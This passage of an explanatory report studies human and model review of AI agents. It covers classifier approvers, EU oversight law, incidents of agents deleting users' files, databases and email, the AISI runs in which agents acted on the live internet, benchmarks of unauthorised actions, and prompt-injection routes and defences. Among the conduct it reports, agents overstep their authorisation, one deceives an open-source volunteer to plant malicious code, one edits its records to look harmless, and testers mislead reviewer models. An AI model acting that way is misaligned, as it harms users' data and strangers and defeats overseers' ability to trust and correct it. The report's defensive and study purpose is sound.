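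In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that a classifier is better than endless confirmation prompts, but he wants more independent tests and notes that 11 per cent of dangerous commands still got through. He describes a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a second package before testing. The command looks like ordinary preparation, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it.

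### Should a model approve?

The best argument for a model reviewer is that it does not tire. In Anthropic's study, the classifier's block rate stayed flat through long sessions, while the testers' fell by more than two-thirds. A company can also test a model reviewer on thousands of past cases and correct its faults before relying on it, which few companies could do with their managers. Anthropic tested its classifier with the safety company Apollo Research, whose synthetic attacks led to changes that cut the classifier's miss rate from 12 to 7 per cent.

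Fatigue also leads people to turn off the check altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts off, so the classifier is an alternative to no review as well as to careful review. Some of the accidents with agents happened in such sessions.

A reviewing model may, however, share the agent's mistakes. An overeager agent reads too much permission into a vague request, and the classifier typically errs by accepting the same reading. The classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, but Anthropic notes that Claude Code may use the session's own model if Sonnet is unavailable, so the agent and the classifier can be the same model. Hiding the agent's explanations reduces one source of shared error, because the classifier has to reach its own conclusion. Using a model from another company might reduce shared error further, and so might Caper's approach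 of supplying evidence that the agent did not write.

A weakness in a classifier also affects every session that uses it, whereas if one tired developer approves a bad command, another may still refuse it. An attacker can search for the classifier's weakness in private. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Codex's reviewer into approving commands, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee. A fixed gate behind the reviewer limits the damage. Claude Code has a partial equivalent in a category of actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, that Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve.

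The objection about accountability is harder to answer with better software. A company can question, retrain or dismiss the finance manager who approves a payment, but a model has no job to lose. One reply is that a person who refuses 50 of 1,000 dangerous commands adds little beyond a name for the record. Aghion and Tirole describe a similar view among legal specialists, who would hold directors and parent companies more liable when they oversee fewer activities and so have more real control. On that reasoning, responsibility for auto mode should rest largely with whoever chose the reviewer, set its rules and decided which actions it may approve. The company should record who that was.

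People may have more real control over plans than over commands. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, against 3 per cent of permission requests. Some of those rejections surely concern taste rather than danger, but they show that users read plans and change the outcome. A company could ask the finance manager to approve the month's batch of payments and its total, have a model check each payment against that approval, and send the manager only the exceptions and the largest sums. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

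### What the law requires of a human overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that humans ("natural persons") can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The amendments of July 2026 left that article unchanged (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) but postponed the high-risk rules (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Most coding agents and expense assistants are probably not high-risk, but an agent that helped decide whom to hire or who gets a loan could be.

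Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. It requires that the people assigned to oversight can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
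- stop the system safely

A provider could therefore use a model to approve individual actions in a high-risk system, but the model would not count as the human overseer. A person would still need the information, time and controls to overrule both the agent and the reviewing model. Being able to reverse an output is of little use once money has left the bank, so the provider would probably have to delay irreversible actions long enough for a person to intervene. A person who approves everything unread would not clearly satisfy the article either, since it requires effective oversight and specifically mentions automation bias.

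The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, and Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify them. A model can't serve as either verifier. The Act allows an exception in policing, migration, border control and asylum if EU or national law treats the double check as disproportionate.

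## Incidents: which output caused the action

People and reviewing models can refuse only the actions that are sent to them. In July 2026, several users reported that a coding agent had deleted their files or data. OpenAI found that such deletions mostly happened where neither a person nor a model had to approve the command. No attacker was involved. To learn from such an accident, a developer needs to know what the user had authorised, which output was decisive, which was binding, and what could have refused the action.

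### Three users' reports

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9, 2026, and within a week three users had publicly blamed it for losing their data. Their accounts rest on their own posts and screenshots.

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the investor Matt Shumer was using Codex's high-autonomy Ultra mode for a cleanup task on his Mac. A review subagent reportedly expanded `$HOME`, the variable for the location of a user's home directory, incorrectly and ran a command to delete the entire directory. By the time Shumer stopped the process, he had lost most of his files.

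In *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, Ticong (2026) relays two more accounts. The developer Joey Kudish said the model finished his task correctly, then began a cleanup he had not requested. A subagent received a wrong or incomplete path and started deleting files from his home directory. He later recovered the files from backups. Another developer, Bruno Lemos, said the model damaged a live production database. In his screenshot, the model wrote that it had "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests", which cleared the database's tables.

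| Report | What the user had authorised | Decisive output | Binding output | What could have refused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shumer | A cleanup | The subagent's wrong expansion of `$HOME` | The subagent's deletion command | A sandbox, an approver or a check on the path |
| Kudish | A task without a cleanup | The decision to clean up, and then the path in the handoff | The subagent's deletion command | A sandbox, an approver or a check on the path |
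| Lemos | Work on his system, to an unclear extent | The choice to run those tests against live data | The command that started the tests | A database account with no right to clear tables |

In both Shumer's and Kudish's losses, a subagent's command committed the system to the action, but if the reports are right, the mistakes came from different components. Shumer's subagent got the path wrong by itself, so a better handoff might not have helped. Kudish's subagent apparently deleted what it had been told to delete, so a developer who rewrote the subagent's standing instructions would be fixing the wrong component. Zhang, Yin and colleagues treat the earliest decisive error as the cause, and by that rule Kudish's loss goes back further, to the decision to start a cleanup at all.

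### What OpenAI confirmed

On July 16, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, published an explanation that Willison (2026) reproduces. OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" of unexpected deletions. Most commonly, the user had turned on full access and was running Codex without the sandbox or automatic review. The model tried to redefine `$HOME` as a temporary directory and deleted the real home directory by mistake.

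A slip like this is easy to make with a shell. Suppose an agent sets `$HOME` to a scratch folder in one command and deletes `$HOME` in the next. If the second command runs in a new shell, `$HOME` has its usual value again, and the command deletes the user's own files. The command's text is the same in both cases, so an approver who saw only the text would have the same difficulty as with `make clean` and would need to see which folder `$HOME` refers to.

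Sottiaux's explanation fits Shumer's report closely. It may also fit Kudish's, since the same confusion could have produced the wrong path. It does not explain Lemos's case, in which the model cleared the database by running tests. Sottiaux named none of the three users, so his statement confirms a pattern but not their individual accounts.

Sottiaux called the deletion an "honest mistake" by the model. This identifies the output that caused the deletion but doesn't explain why the system carried it out. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes him as saying that automatic review checks for such high-risk actions and rejects them. With full access, however, Codex doesn't request approval, so a deletion command never reaches a reviewer.

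OpenAI had also seen related behaviour in its own testing. Ticong describes a case from the GPT-5.6 system card in which a user approved the removal of three named virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, stopped their running processes and force-deleted workspaces that may have held unsaved work. The user had approved only the named machines, so the output that caused the deletions was the agent's choice of substitutes. A tool that checked each machine's name against the approval would have blocked these actions.

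The system card warned more generally that the model could be overly persistent and could treat anything the user had not explicitly prohibited as permitted. A user relying on instructions to restrict such a model would have to list everything that is off limits, and few people starting a cleanup would think to include their home directory.

### The August fix and later reports

Sottiaux promised changes to the instructions that Codex gives the model, more guidance towards safer permission modes, and extra safeguards in the surrounding software. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Decoder, describes the August fixes. Codex now checks the target of a deletion command before running it, and OpenAI closed a way for full access to be turned on unintentionally. The second fix suggests that some users may never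 have chosen the mode that committed Codex to carrying out the model's command.

An unsigned Daily News summary, *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, adds that OpenAI told Codex not to reuse system variables such as `$HOME` and trained the models further against destructive behaviour. These measures should make bad commands rarer, while the check on the target can stop a bad command whatever led the model to write it. But the check covers only deletions that the software recognises, and it probably would not have prevented tests from clearing Lemos's tables.

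Problems with Codex continued after August. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, GitHub user lasertiger blames a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, for damage costing more than 10,000 dollars. The account is unconfirmed, but a check on deletion targets might never have applied because the request was to reboot a server, not delete anything.

Other companies' agents have made similar mistakes. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the model mistook a home directory for a temporary backup and erased it while trying to undo an error. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that an automatic safety switch to the older model Opus 4.8 came shortly before the deletion and may have contributed to it. If it did, a safety classifier's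 output was one of the causes of the deletion, although the classifier did not act on the files itself.

### A rule that existed only as text

OpenClaw, an open-source agent, deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, after she had told it to wait. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts that on February 23, 2026 she ran it on her real inbox, asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

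The real inbox was much larger. The software had to shorten the conversation to fit all the mail into the model's working memory, and the rule appears to have been lost in the process. The agent started deleting. Yue told it to stop from her phone, but that had no effect, and she had to rush to the computer it was running on.

Yue had authorised the agent only to read and suggest. If this account is right, the decisive output was the shortened conversation, which came from a housekeeping step that few people would think of as a component. Each deletion call was binding because the agent had permission to delete mail and nothing checked whether Yue had agreed. Her messages from the phone were also advisory. With an access key that allowed reading but not deleting, every deletion call would have failed, however the software had shortened the conversation.

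It is also possible that the model still had the rule and ignored it, as seems to have happened in many of the MasDrift runs. When Yue asked whether the agent remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". This reply is weak evidence because her question restated the rule, so a model that had lost it could have written the same answer. To find out whether the model still had the rule, someone would need a copy of the text it received just before the first deletion.

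### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a more serious incident while comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to solve a security challenge. AISI ran seven models 122 times in total, according to its *Incident Report*. In ten of those runs, between July 25 and 28, 2026, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet.

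AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts and material that earlier agents had left in public. Most of the actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent, so the figures are a poor basis for estimating how often this would happen elsewhere.

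In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI's investigation has found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI's authorisation is less clear than in the cases above. It had opened internet access so that agents could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. It had not told the agents to avoid other uses of the internet or to leave real people alone, because it had not thought such instructions necessary for models with alignment training. Still, few people would read "solve this challenge" as permission to deceive a stranger.

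Part of the cause was a misconfigured task prompt from AISI, which in a number of runs led the agent to believe, wrongly, that no solution existed within the intended scope. AISI doubts that this fully explains the behaviour, since in some runs an agent overstepped even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. AISI is also unsure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

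The same agent's output was enough to cause some actions but not others. A message to a stranger took effect once it left AISI's network, and nothing along the way was designed to block it. The code change was only a proposal because the project required a person to approve it. AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. In July, general security monitoring raised the alarm only after the agent had acted, and AISI then ended all the runs within an hour. It is now adding detailed network controls to its cyber ranges and monitoring that can block actions during a run.

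No agent broke out of its sandbox, so Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, in which an agent uses access it already has for something nobody meant it to do. In a containment failure, by contrast, the agent defeats the controls around it. Bhushan cites research evaluations at OpenAI in which models got past isolation controls and into other organisations' systems. A stronger sandbox helps prevent containment failures, but it would not have protected Yue's mailbox, because the agent had legitimate access to it.

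### How often agents overstep

Incidents become public because something went wrong, so they don't show how often failures occur. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to measure that rate, AuthorizationBench, which they present in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They started from 44 documented cases, collected from social media, forums, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research. They varied the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent to produce 286 tasks in ten fields, from travel to healthcare.

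Each task comes with what they call an authorisation contract:

A = (I, C, O)

I is the user's instruction, C is a list of criteria for completing the task, and O is a list of actions the instruction did not authorise. A run is complete if it meets at least one criterion in C, and out of authorisation if it includes at least one action in O. The two judgements are separate. In one task, a user asks an agent to find the cause of a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent posts the user's sensitive code on the forum under the user's name, then reports the right fix. This run is both complete and out of authorisation.

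The sandbox blocks nothing in O, because the aim is to see what agents do when they can overstep. It also guarantees an authorised way to finish. A simulated user is always available but speaks only when the agent asks, and refuses any proposal that goes beyond the instruction.

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested four models (Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash) at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent frameworks. They ran each of 286 tasks once in every combination, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 19.2 per cent of runs. Across combinations, the rate ranged from 10.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort to 26.6 per cent for GLM 5.3.

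| Comparison | Share of runs with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% |
| The action does direct harm, or does none | 17.9% or 20.8% |
| Planted instruction or ordinary pressure | 17.6% or 23.5% |
| Agent asked the user before finishing, or did not | 14.0% or 21.6% |

The second and third rows come from matched pairs of tasks. The difference in the second is small enough to be due to chance. The third is more surprising because ordinary circumstances, such as a vague request, led to more overstepping than text planted to cause it.

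Of the 6,327 runs that completed the task, 19.1 per cent contained an unauthorised action, almost the same as the overall rate. A company that measured only task completion would miss all of these, and one that looked only for direct harm would miss more than a third of the unauthorised actions across the benchmark.

Asking the user looks useful, and the association held after Zhang, Li and colleagues adjusted for model, framework, reasoning effort and field. But the study did not randomly assign agents to ask, so those that asked may be more careful in general. The simulated user also refused every unauthorised proposal, whereas a tired person would refuse far fewer.

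Zhang, Li and colleagues built every task behind the 19.2 per cent figure around a situation that has led agents to overstep. Their statement that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what the user authorised would therefore hold only if everyday tasks were as tempting. On the other hand, the benchmark counts only the actions listed in O, so it misses any other overstepping. MasDrift's single agents took a reserved action in just 0.4 per cent of tasks, but its users stated their limits outright, whereas in the forum example the agent has to infer that reading a forum does not include posting there. The two benchmarks also used mostly different models.

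The measurements seem sound. A language model judged the runs, and on a sample of 100 it agreed with a person on 97 of the authorisation labels. Repeating 30 of the tasks three times in every combination gave nearly the same share of runs that finished safely.

### Commitments made in words

A system can also commit a company without calling any tool. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal considered a case in which an airline's chatbot contradicted its web page. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page on the same website stating that the airline did not give the reduction after the journey. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, and Air Canada refused.

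Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal disagreed, finding that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything there, and that a customer had no reason to know that one part was more reliable than another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

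The airline had authorised only the policy on the page. The chatbot's answer was decisive, because the tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have paid full fare to fly at short notice. It was also binding in practice, because it went straight to the customer and no component could withdraw it before Moffatt acted on it. The correct page did not protect against the error, because no software checked the chatbot's answer against it. A gate that let the chatbot answer refund questions only with the policy's text would have prevented the loss.

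The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, meaning the airline had carelessly given false information that a customer reasonably relied on. It did not hold that the chatbot had made a contract. The decision does not bind other courts, and the sum was small, but the reasoning would apply equally to an expense assistant that told an employee to book a hotel because the company would pay.

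Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, automated systems can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The United Nations' Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which countries can choose to enact, attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even when the result was unexpected. It makes an exception if that person could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew or should have known that. So if a company's AI booking agent ordered 30 hotel rooms instead of 3, the company would usually have to pay, unless the mistake should have been obvious to the hotel.

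Under these rules, it makes little difference which component produced the words. The customer or the hotel can hold the company responsible without knowing how many models it uses. The company still has to find the component to avoid paying for the same error again.

### Finding the decisive step afterwards

Early attempts to use language models to find the cause of a failure in long logs had poor results. In 2025, Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested three automated methods on Who&When, their set of labelled failure logs. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the decisive step in 14.2 per cent. Some methods did worse than random guessing, and the reasoning models of the time, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, were not good enough for practical use either.

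Newer methods rely less on a model's overall impression of a log. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* first maps which steps depend on which. It then traces how errors spread or repeat in loops, shortlists candidate steps, and tests whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. It reports the best step-level accuracy so far on Who&When. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) gives an example of the kind of error these methods look for. At step 6 of one run, an agent responsible for validation used an assumed price instead of the one the system had already extracted, which made the rest of the run go wrong. *DCFA* (2026) notes that existing methods do worse on long logs, which is a problem when agents work for hours.

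The test may be part of the difficulty. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that models score badly because benchmarks like Who&When accept only one cause per failure, when several are often defensible. It recommends asking several models, several times each, and collecting the different causes they find. The criticism is fair, because Who&When's human experts were unsure about many of their labels. A list of three plausible causes is more useful to an engineer than one wrong answer, because the engineer could add a check at each one. Such a list helps less when two suppliers disagree about whose component caused the loss.

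Definitions of the failing step differ too. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines it as the point of no return:

t* = the earliest step after which every feasible continuation ends in failure

In the expense assistant, the point of no return is probably the orchestrator's payment call. After the receipt model's bad summary, the orchestrator could still have asked for the photograph, even if that was unlikely. After the payment call, nothing could have stopped the transfer. The point of no return is therefore the binding output, while Who&When's decisive error is the summary. The first is useful for deciding where to put a gate, and the second for deciding which component to improve. Methods that identify different outputs for the same failure may therefore differ only in purpose.

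Any of these methods depends on what the system saved. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* assumes a record of each step with its input, its output and the agent that acted. The incidents suggest several additions:

- the text each model received after any shortening, which could show whether Yue's rule was still there
- every handoff in full, without which nobody can tell whether Kudish's subagent or the agent above it got the path wrong
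- each command as it ran, with the values of its variables and the folder it ran in
- the model behind each output, including any automatic switch
- the permission mode in force, and who or what turned it on
- each approval, with exactly what the approver saw, such as the names of three virtual machines

Bhushan adds that logs should record the person, the agent and the running program separately instead of under one shared account. If every payment appears under the name "expense-service", an investigator can't tell the orchestrator's calls from a worker's.

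An agent's own explanation can't replace these records, because a model can write a plausible account of something it has no information about. The agent should not be able to change or delete the records. In AISI's incident, after someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A log in Shumer's home directory might have disappeared along with his other files.

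Complete inputs also let engineers test a suspected cause. They can restore a copy of the files, correct one output and rerun the later steps. In Kudish's case, they could give the subagent the right path and see whether it still deleted too much. For the expense company, complete inputs would include the photographed receipt. If the company saved only the summary, engineers reading its log would see four components correctly handling what looked like a valid claim.

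## Prompt injection and explicit authority boundaries

The expense company lost 100 dollars because a summary left out one line of a receipt. An attacker could cause a worse payment by adding a line. The receipt model can't pay anyone, but the orchestrator relies on its summaries. An attacker who influences a summary therefore doesn't need to reach the orchestrator or the payment tool.

### From the receipt to the payment

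Suppose a dishonest hotel prints on its receipts that reimbursements for the stay should go to a new bank account, which belongs to the hotel's owner.

| Stage | What happens to the planted line | Status of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | The receipt model copies the new account into its summary | Advisory, but decisive |
| Plan | The orchestrator drafts a payment to that account | A proposal |
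| Review | The reviewer finds that the draft agrees with the summary | Advisory |
| Payment | The orchestrator writes the call, and the payment tool runs it | Binding |

The line becomes more believable when it moves from the receipt to the summary, because a stranger's claim now looks like a finding by another part of the company's own system. Outsiders can reach the receipt model more easily than any other component, yet an AuthorityLens audit would give that model a score of zero for payments.

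*SoK* (Yang, Xu et al., 2026) reviews 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and describes the same route, in which an attacker's content passes through honest specialist agents to a privileged tool. It also warns against blaming the handoffs too quickly. A single agent that read receipts and paid claims might have obeyed the same line, so a tester has to repeat the attack without the handoffs to find out what they add.

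Planted text can make a system take an extra action, or it can change a value in an action the system was already going to take. The hotel's line changes only the account number. Several defences stop extra actions much more reliably than they stop wrong values.

### Two demonstrations

Ji and colleagues attacked a household system built on AIOS-AutoGen, a framework in which agents broadcast messages to one another. The user had installed a web-search agent from an outside source, and its hidden instructions told it to ask for the front door to be unlocked before each search. The search agent had no access to the lock, but a trusted lock agent received the message and unlocked the door. They also found that a search agent without hidden instructions could pass on the same request after reading planted text, and they reproduced the attacks on two other frameworks.

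The second demonstration leaked personal data. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, asked a team of three GPT-5.2 agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted request to send a copy to an outside email address. The database agent and the orchestrator took the same steps they would have taken without it. The notification agent received the planted request as part of its instructions and emailed the applicants' details to that address. All three agents were running CaMeL, a defence designed to keep planted text from determining an agent's actions.

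### Separating planning from reading

A model is exposed to injection when it reads strangers' text and also chooses actions. The dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, divides these jobs between a planner and a reader. The planner sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but never the untrusted text. The reader sees the untrusted text but has no tools. An expense claim would go like this:

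1. The finance manager asks the system to pay a hotel claim if it fits the policy. The planner writes a short program: get an amount from the receipt, compare it with the limit, look up the employee's account, and pay.
2. Ordinary code runs the program. It gives the receipt to the reader and asks for the amount.
3. The reader returns 100. The code stores this number as a variable, and the planner never sees it.
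4. The code checks the number against the limit, fetches the account from the employee records and calls the payment tool.

The hotel's line about a new account has no effect, because the program never takes an account from the reader's output. A different line might still cause the reader to return 1,000 instead of 100, and the program would use that amount.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines this split with checks on values. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL tags each value with its sources and with the parties who may read it. When the program calls a tool, a policy written in code examines the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. The expense company could use this policy:

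allow pay(account, amount) only if the employee records are the sole source of account

The tags stay with values as the program uses them. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a reader takes a recipient's address from an untrusted email. Text planted in the email can't change the subject or body of the message the system sends, and the address remains marked as untrusted, so a policy can reject it.

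This protection is hard to apply when the user has asked for a value from untrusted text. Ji and colleagues had a homeowner ask a CaMeL assistant to give door access to a daughter whose ID was in a recent message. Text added to that message supplied another ID, and the attacker got access even though the planner's program was correct. A policy against using IDs from messages would have stopped the attack but also blocked the owner's request. Showing the owner the ID before granting access is probably the best available solution.

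### When one agent's data becomes another's instruction

CaMeL failed to protect the job applicants because the orchestrator's program inserted the database summary into a sentence addressed to the notification agent, whose planner treated the whole sentence as its user's request. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, and they prove that protecting each agent separately cannot rule it out. If one tool returns untrusted text, and agents can use tool results in requests to each other, at least one possible user request lets that text shape another agent's plan.

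The multi-CaMeL extension splits each handoff into an instruction and a set of variables. The code prevents the instruction from depending on any tool's result. The notification agent's planner would see only an instruction to send the attached content to the attached recipient, not the content itself.

They tested both versions on MultiAgentDojo, in which an orchestrator hands office, banking, Slack and travel tasks to specialised subagents. The table shows how often the 949 attacks on each model succeeded.

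| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The small gap between the last two columns probably understates the value of multi-CaMeL. The benchmark's attacks did not specifically target handoffs, but an attacker who knew the design would, as the applicant case shows. Flash Lite's low rate is not evidence of good judgement, because it completed only 27.8 per cent of the ordinary tasks and may have been too weak to carry out many attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on values, so the table shows only the effect of separating planning from reading.

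On 112 industrial maintenance tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by another 0.85 for those two models.

Most of the failures happened because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. If a receipt was in yen, an ordinary agent could look up the exchange rate, but a CaMeL agent could do so only if its planner had included that step in the program. Some failures were less visible. When a subagent couldn't find data for the requested period, it sometimes returned data for a nearby one, and the program used it as if it were the data requested. CaMeL is also much slower than filters and prompt-based defences, according to *ToolFence* (2026).

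### Rules about where information has been

Mandatory access control means that a system enforces fixed rules regardless of what the programs inside it request. Ji and colleagues apply the idea in SEAgent, which leaves the agent free to replan as it goes. Each tool, agent and database has labels, such as whether its content is trusted and how sensitive its actions are. SEAgent records which component has passed information to which, and checks this graph before every tool call. Its main rule against injection is roughly:

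deny B if A → … → B, where A returns unfiltered outside content and B is a moderately or highly sensitive action that writes or executes something

The dots stand for any number of steps in between. A similar rule for untrusted agents blocked the request to unlock the door, even though the request came through the trusted lock agent.

On AgentDojo, the single-agent benchmark from which MultiAgentDojo derives, attacks succeeded 39.14 per cent of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on other benchmarks, including API-Bank, a set of tool-use dialogues. There, SEAgent reduced the share of correct tool calls from 72.97 to 68.29 per cent on average, and from 74.39 to 50 per cent in tasks that needed two tools. SEAgent raised success rates in a separate multi-agent test, but its rules were switched off there, so the gain must have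 come from its memory management.

These tests may understate how much the rule would hinder an agent whose job is to act on what it reads. A receipt is unfiltered outside content and a payment is a sensitive action, so the rule would deny every expense claim. The company could have SEAgent ask a person instead, but that would bring back approval prompts and the fatigue they cause. It could also label receipts as trusted, but then the hotel's line would get through. Ji and colleagues face the same choice in one version of the API-Bank test, where both false alarms involved a Wikipedia tool. They suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this would remove the protection along with the false alarms.

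### Permission for one call

A finer rule can look at the argument that matters instead of everything the agent has read. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a system that makes an agent obtain a signed token for each tool call. The agent states a purpose, such as paying a bill, and ordinary code checks the request against a policy. In their banking example, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. The rule for protected arguments, such as a payment's recipient, is:

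deny the call if the argument's only support is untrusted content

AgentCap would reject the hotel's account number because it appears only on the receipt. It would accept the employee's usual account if the company had marked its employee records as trusted. It would also accept a new recipient whom the user names in the request, which ScopeGate's fixed list of accounts would not allow.

An agent can pass a token to a subagent, but only for the same action and resource. The subagent's token can't last longer or allow more calls than the original, and each further handoff counts toward a fixed limit. A message alone grants no permission, so the lock agent could have received the request to unlock the door without gaining permission to act on it.

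| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Fall in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 2.0 points |

This trade-off is better than CaMeL's, although the tests differ. The defence also requires someone to decide, for every tool, which arguments need protection and which fields count as trusted. Some of the attacks that still succeeded used an argument or a field that the policy did not cover. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote their policies from the benchmarks' own tool and task descriptions, ran each test once, and did not test attackers who adapt to the defence.

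AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30 per cent after every refused call. With the default settings, an agent loses the right to change anything after two refusals in quick succession, and all its permissions after three. This contains a hijacked agent quickly, but it may also let an attacker easily shut down a company's expense system, since three planted lines that each provoke a forbidden call might be enough.

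### Replanning from a fixed list of failures

Orchestrators often have to change a plan because a step has failed, and they usually learn why from the agent that failed. If that agent is malicious, it can put instructions in its explanation. Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Kaer*, take away the free text. A failing agent chooses from a list of fixed conditions, such as "information not found" or "endpoint access denied", and the planner sees only the condition. The planner can then make seven kinds of repair, which include running a step again, giving it to another agent and adding a new step. Ordinary code accepts the new plan only if, for every step,

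capabilities used ⊆ capabilities of the assigned agent ∩ capabilities the user allowed for the task

and each agent's output goes only to agents that its policy names. A capability beyond what the user allowed requires the user's explicit consent.

Mallick and colleagues built 14 tasks that can't be completed as planned, such as reading invoices with a broken document reader, and made one agent malicious. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 820 attacks and 70 ordinary runs per system. Magentic-One has no defence, while ControlValve checks the orchestrator's choices against rules written before the task starts.

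| System | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 65.0% | 91.4% |
| ControlValve | 30.2% | 54.3% |
| Kaer with failure reports in free text | 24.3% | 74.3% |
| Kaer | 7.7% | 64.3% |

The last two rows differ only in the fixed list. It prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that still got through with free text, but lowered task completion by ten percentage points. That drop is uncertain because it amounts to only seven runs, and with GPT-5.6 Terra the fixed list led to slightly more completed tasks. The drop is clearer in the comparison with Magentic-One, where Kaer loses more than a quarter of the tasks. Most of these losses occur when an agent discovers something the list can't express, such as the name of the website that has the missing figure.

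A planner that never reads its agents' work can't detect bad work. In one attack, the malicious agent did nothing and reported success. This worked in 34 per cent of trials against Kaer and never against Magentic-One, whose orchestrator reads every reply. Malicious text could also reach the next agent in the output of a step reported as successful. Mallick and colleagues therefore added a model that checks each output but can only accept it or choose from the same list of failures. Against an agent that always reported success, this raised the share of attacks blocked from about 87 to 96.8 per cent for both GPT-5.6 models.

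### Signed purchases

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) places its authority boundary around the transaction. The version that researchers attacked uses three signed mandates: one for what the user wants, one for the contents of the cart and one for the payment. Any party can verify that nobody changed the purchase after approval. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, 2026) examined the newer version 0.2 and found that this protection still does not cover the messages and tool results that shape a purchase before approval.

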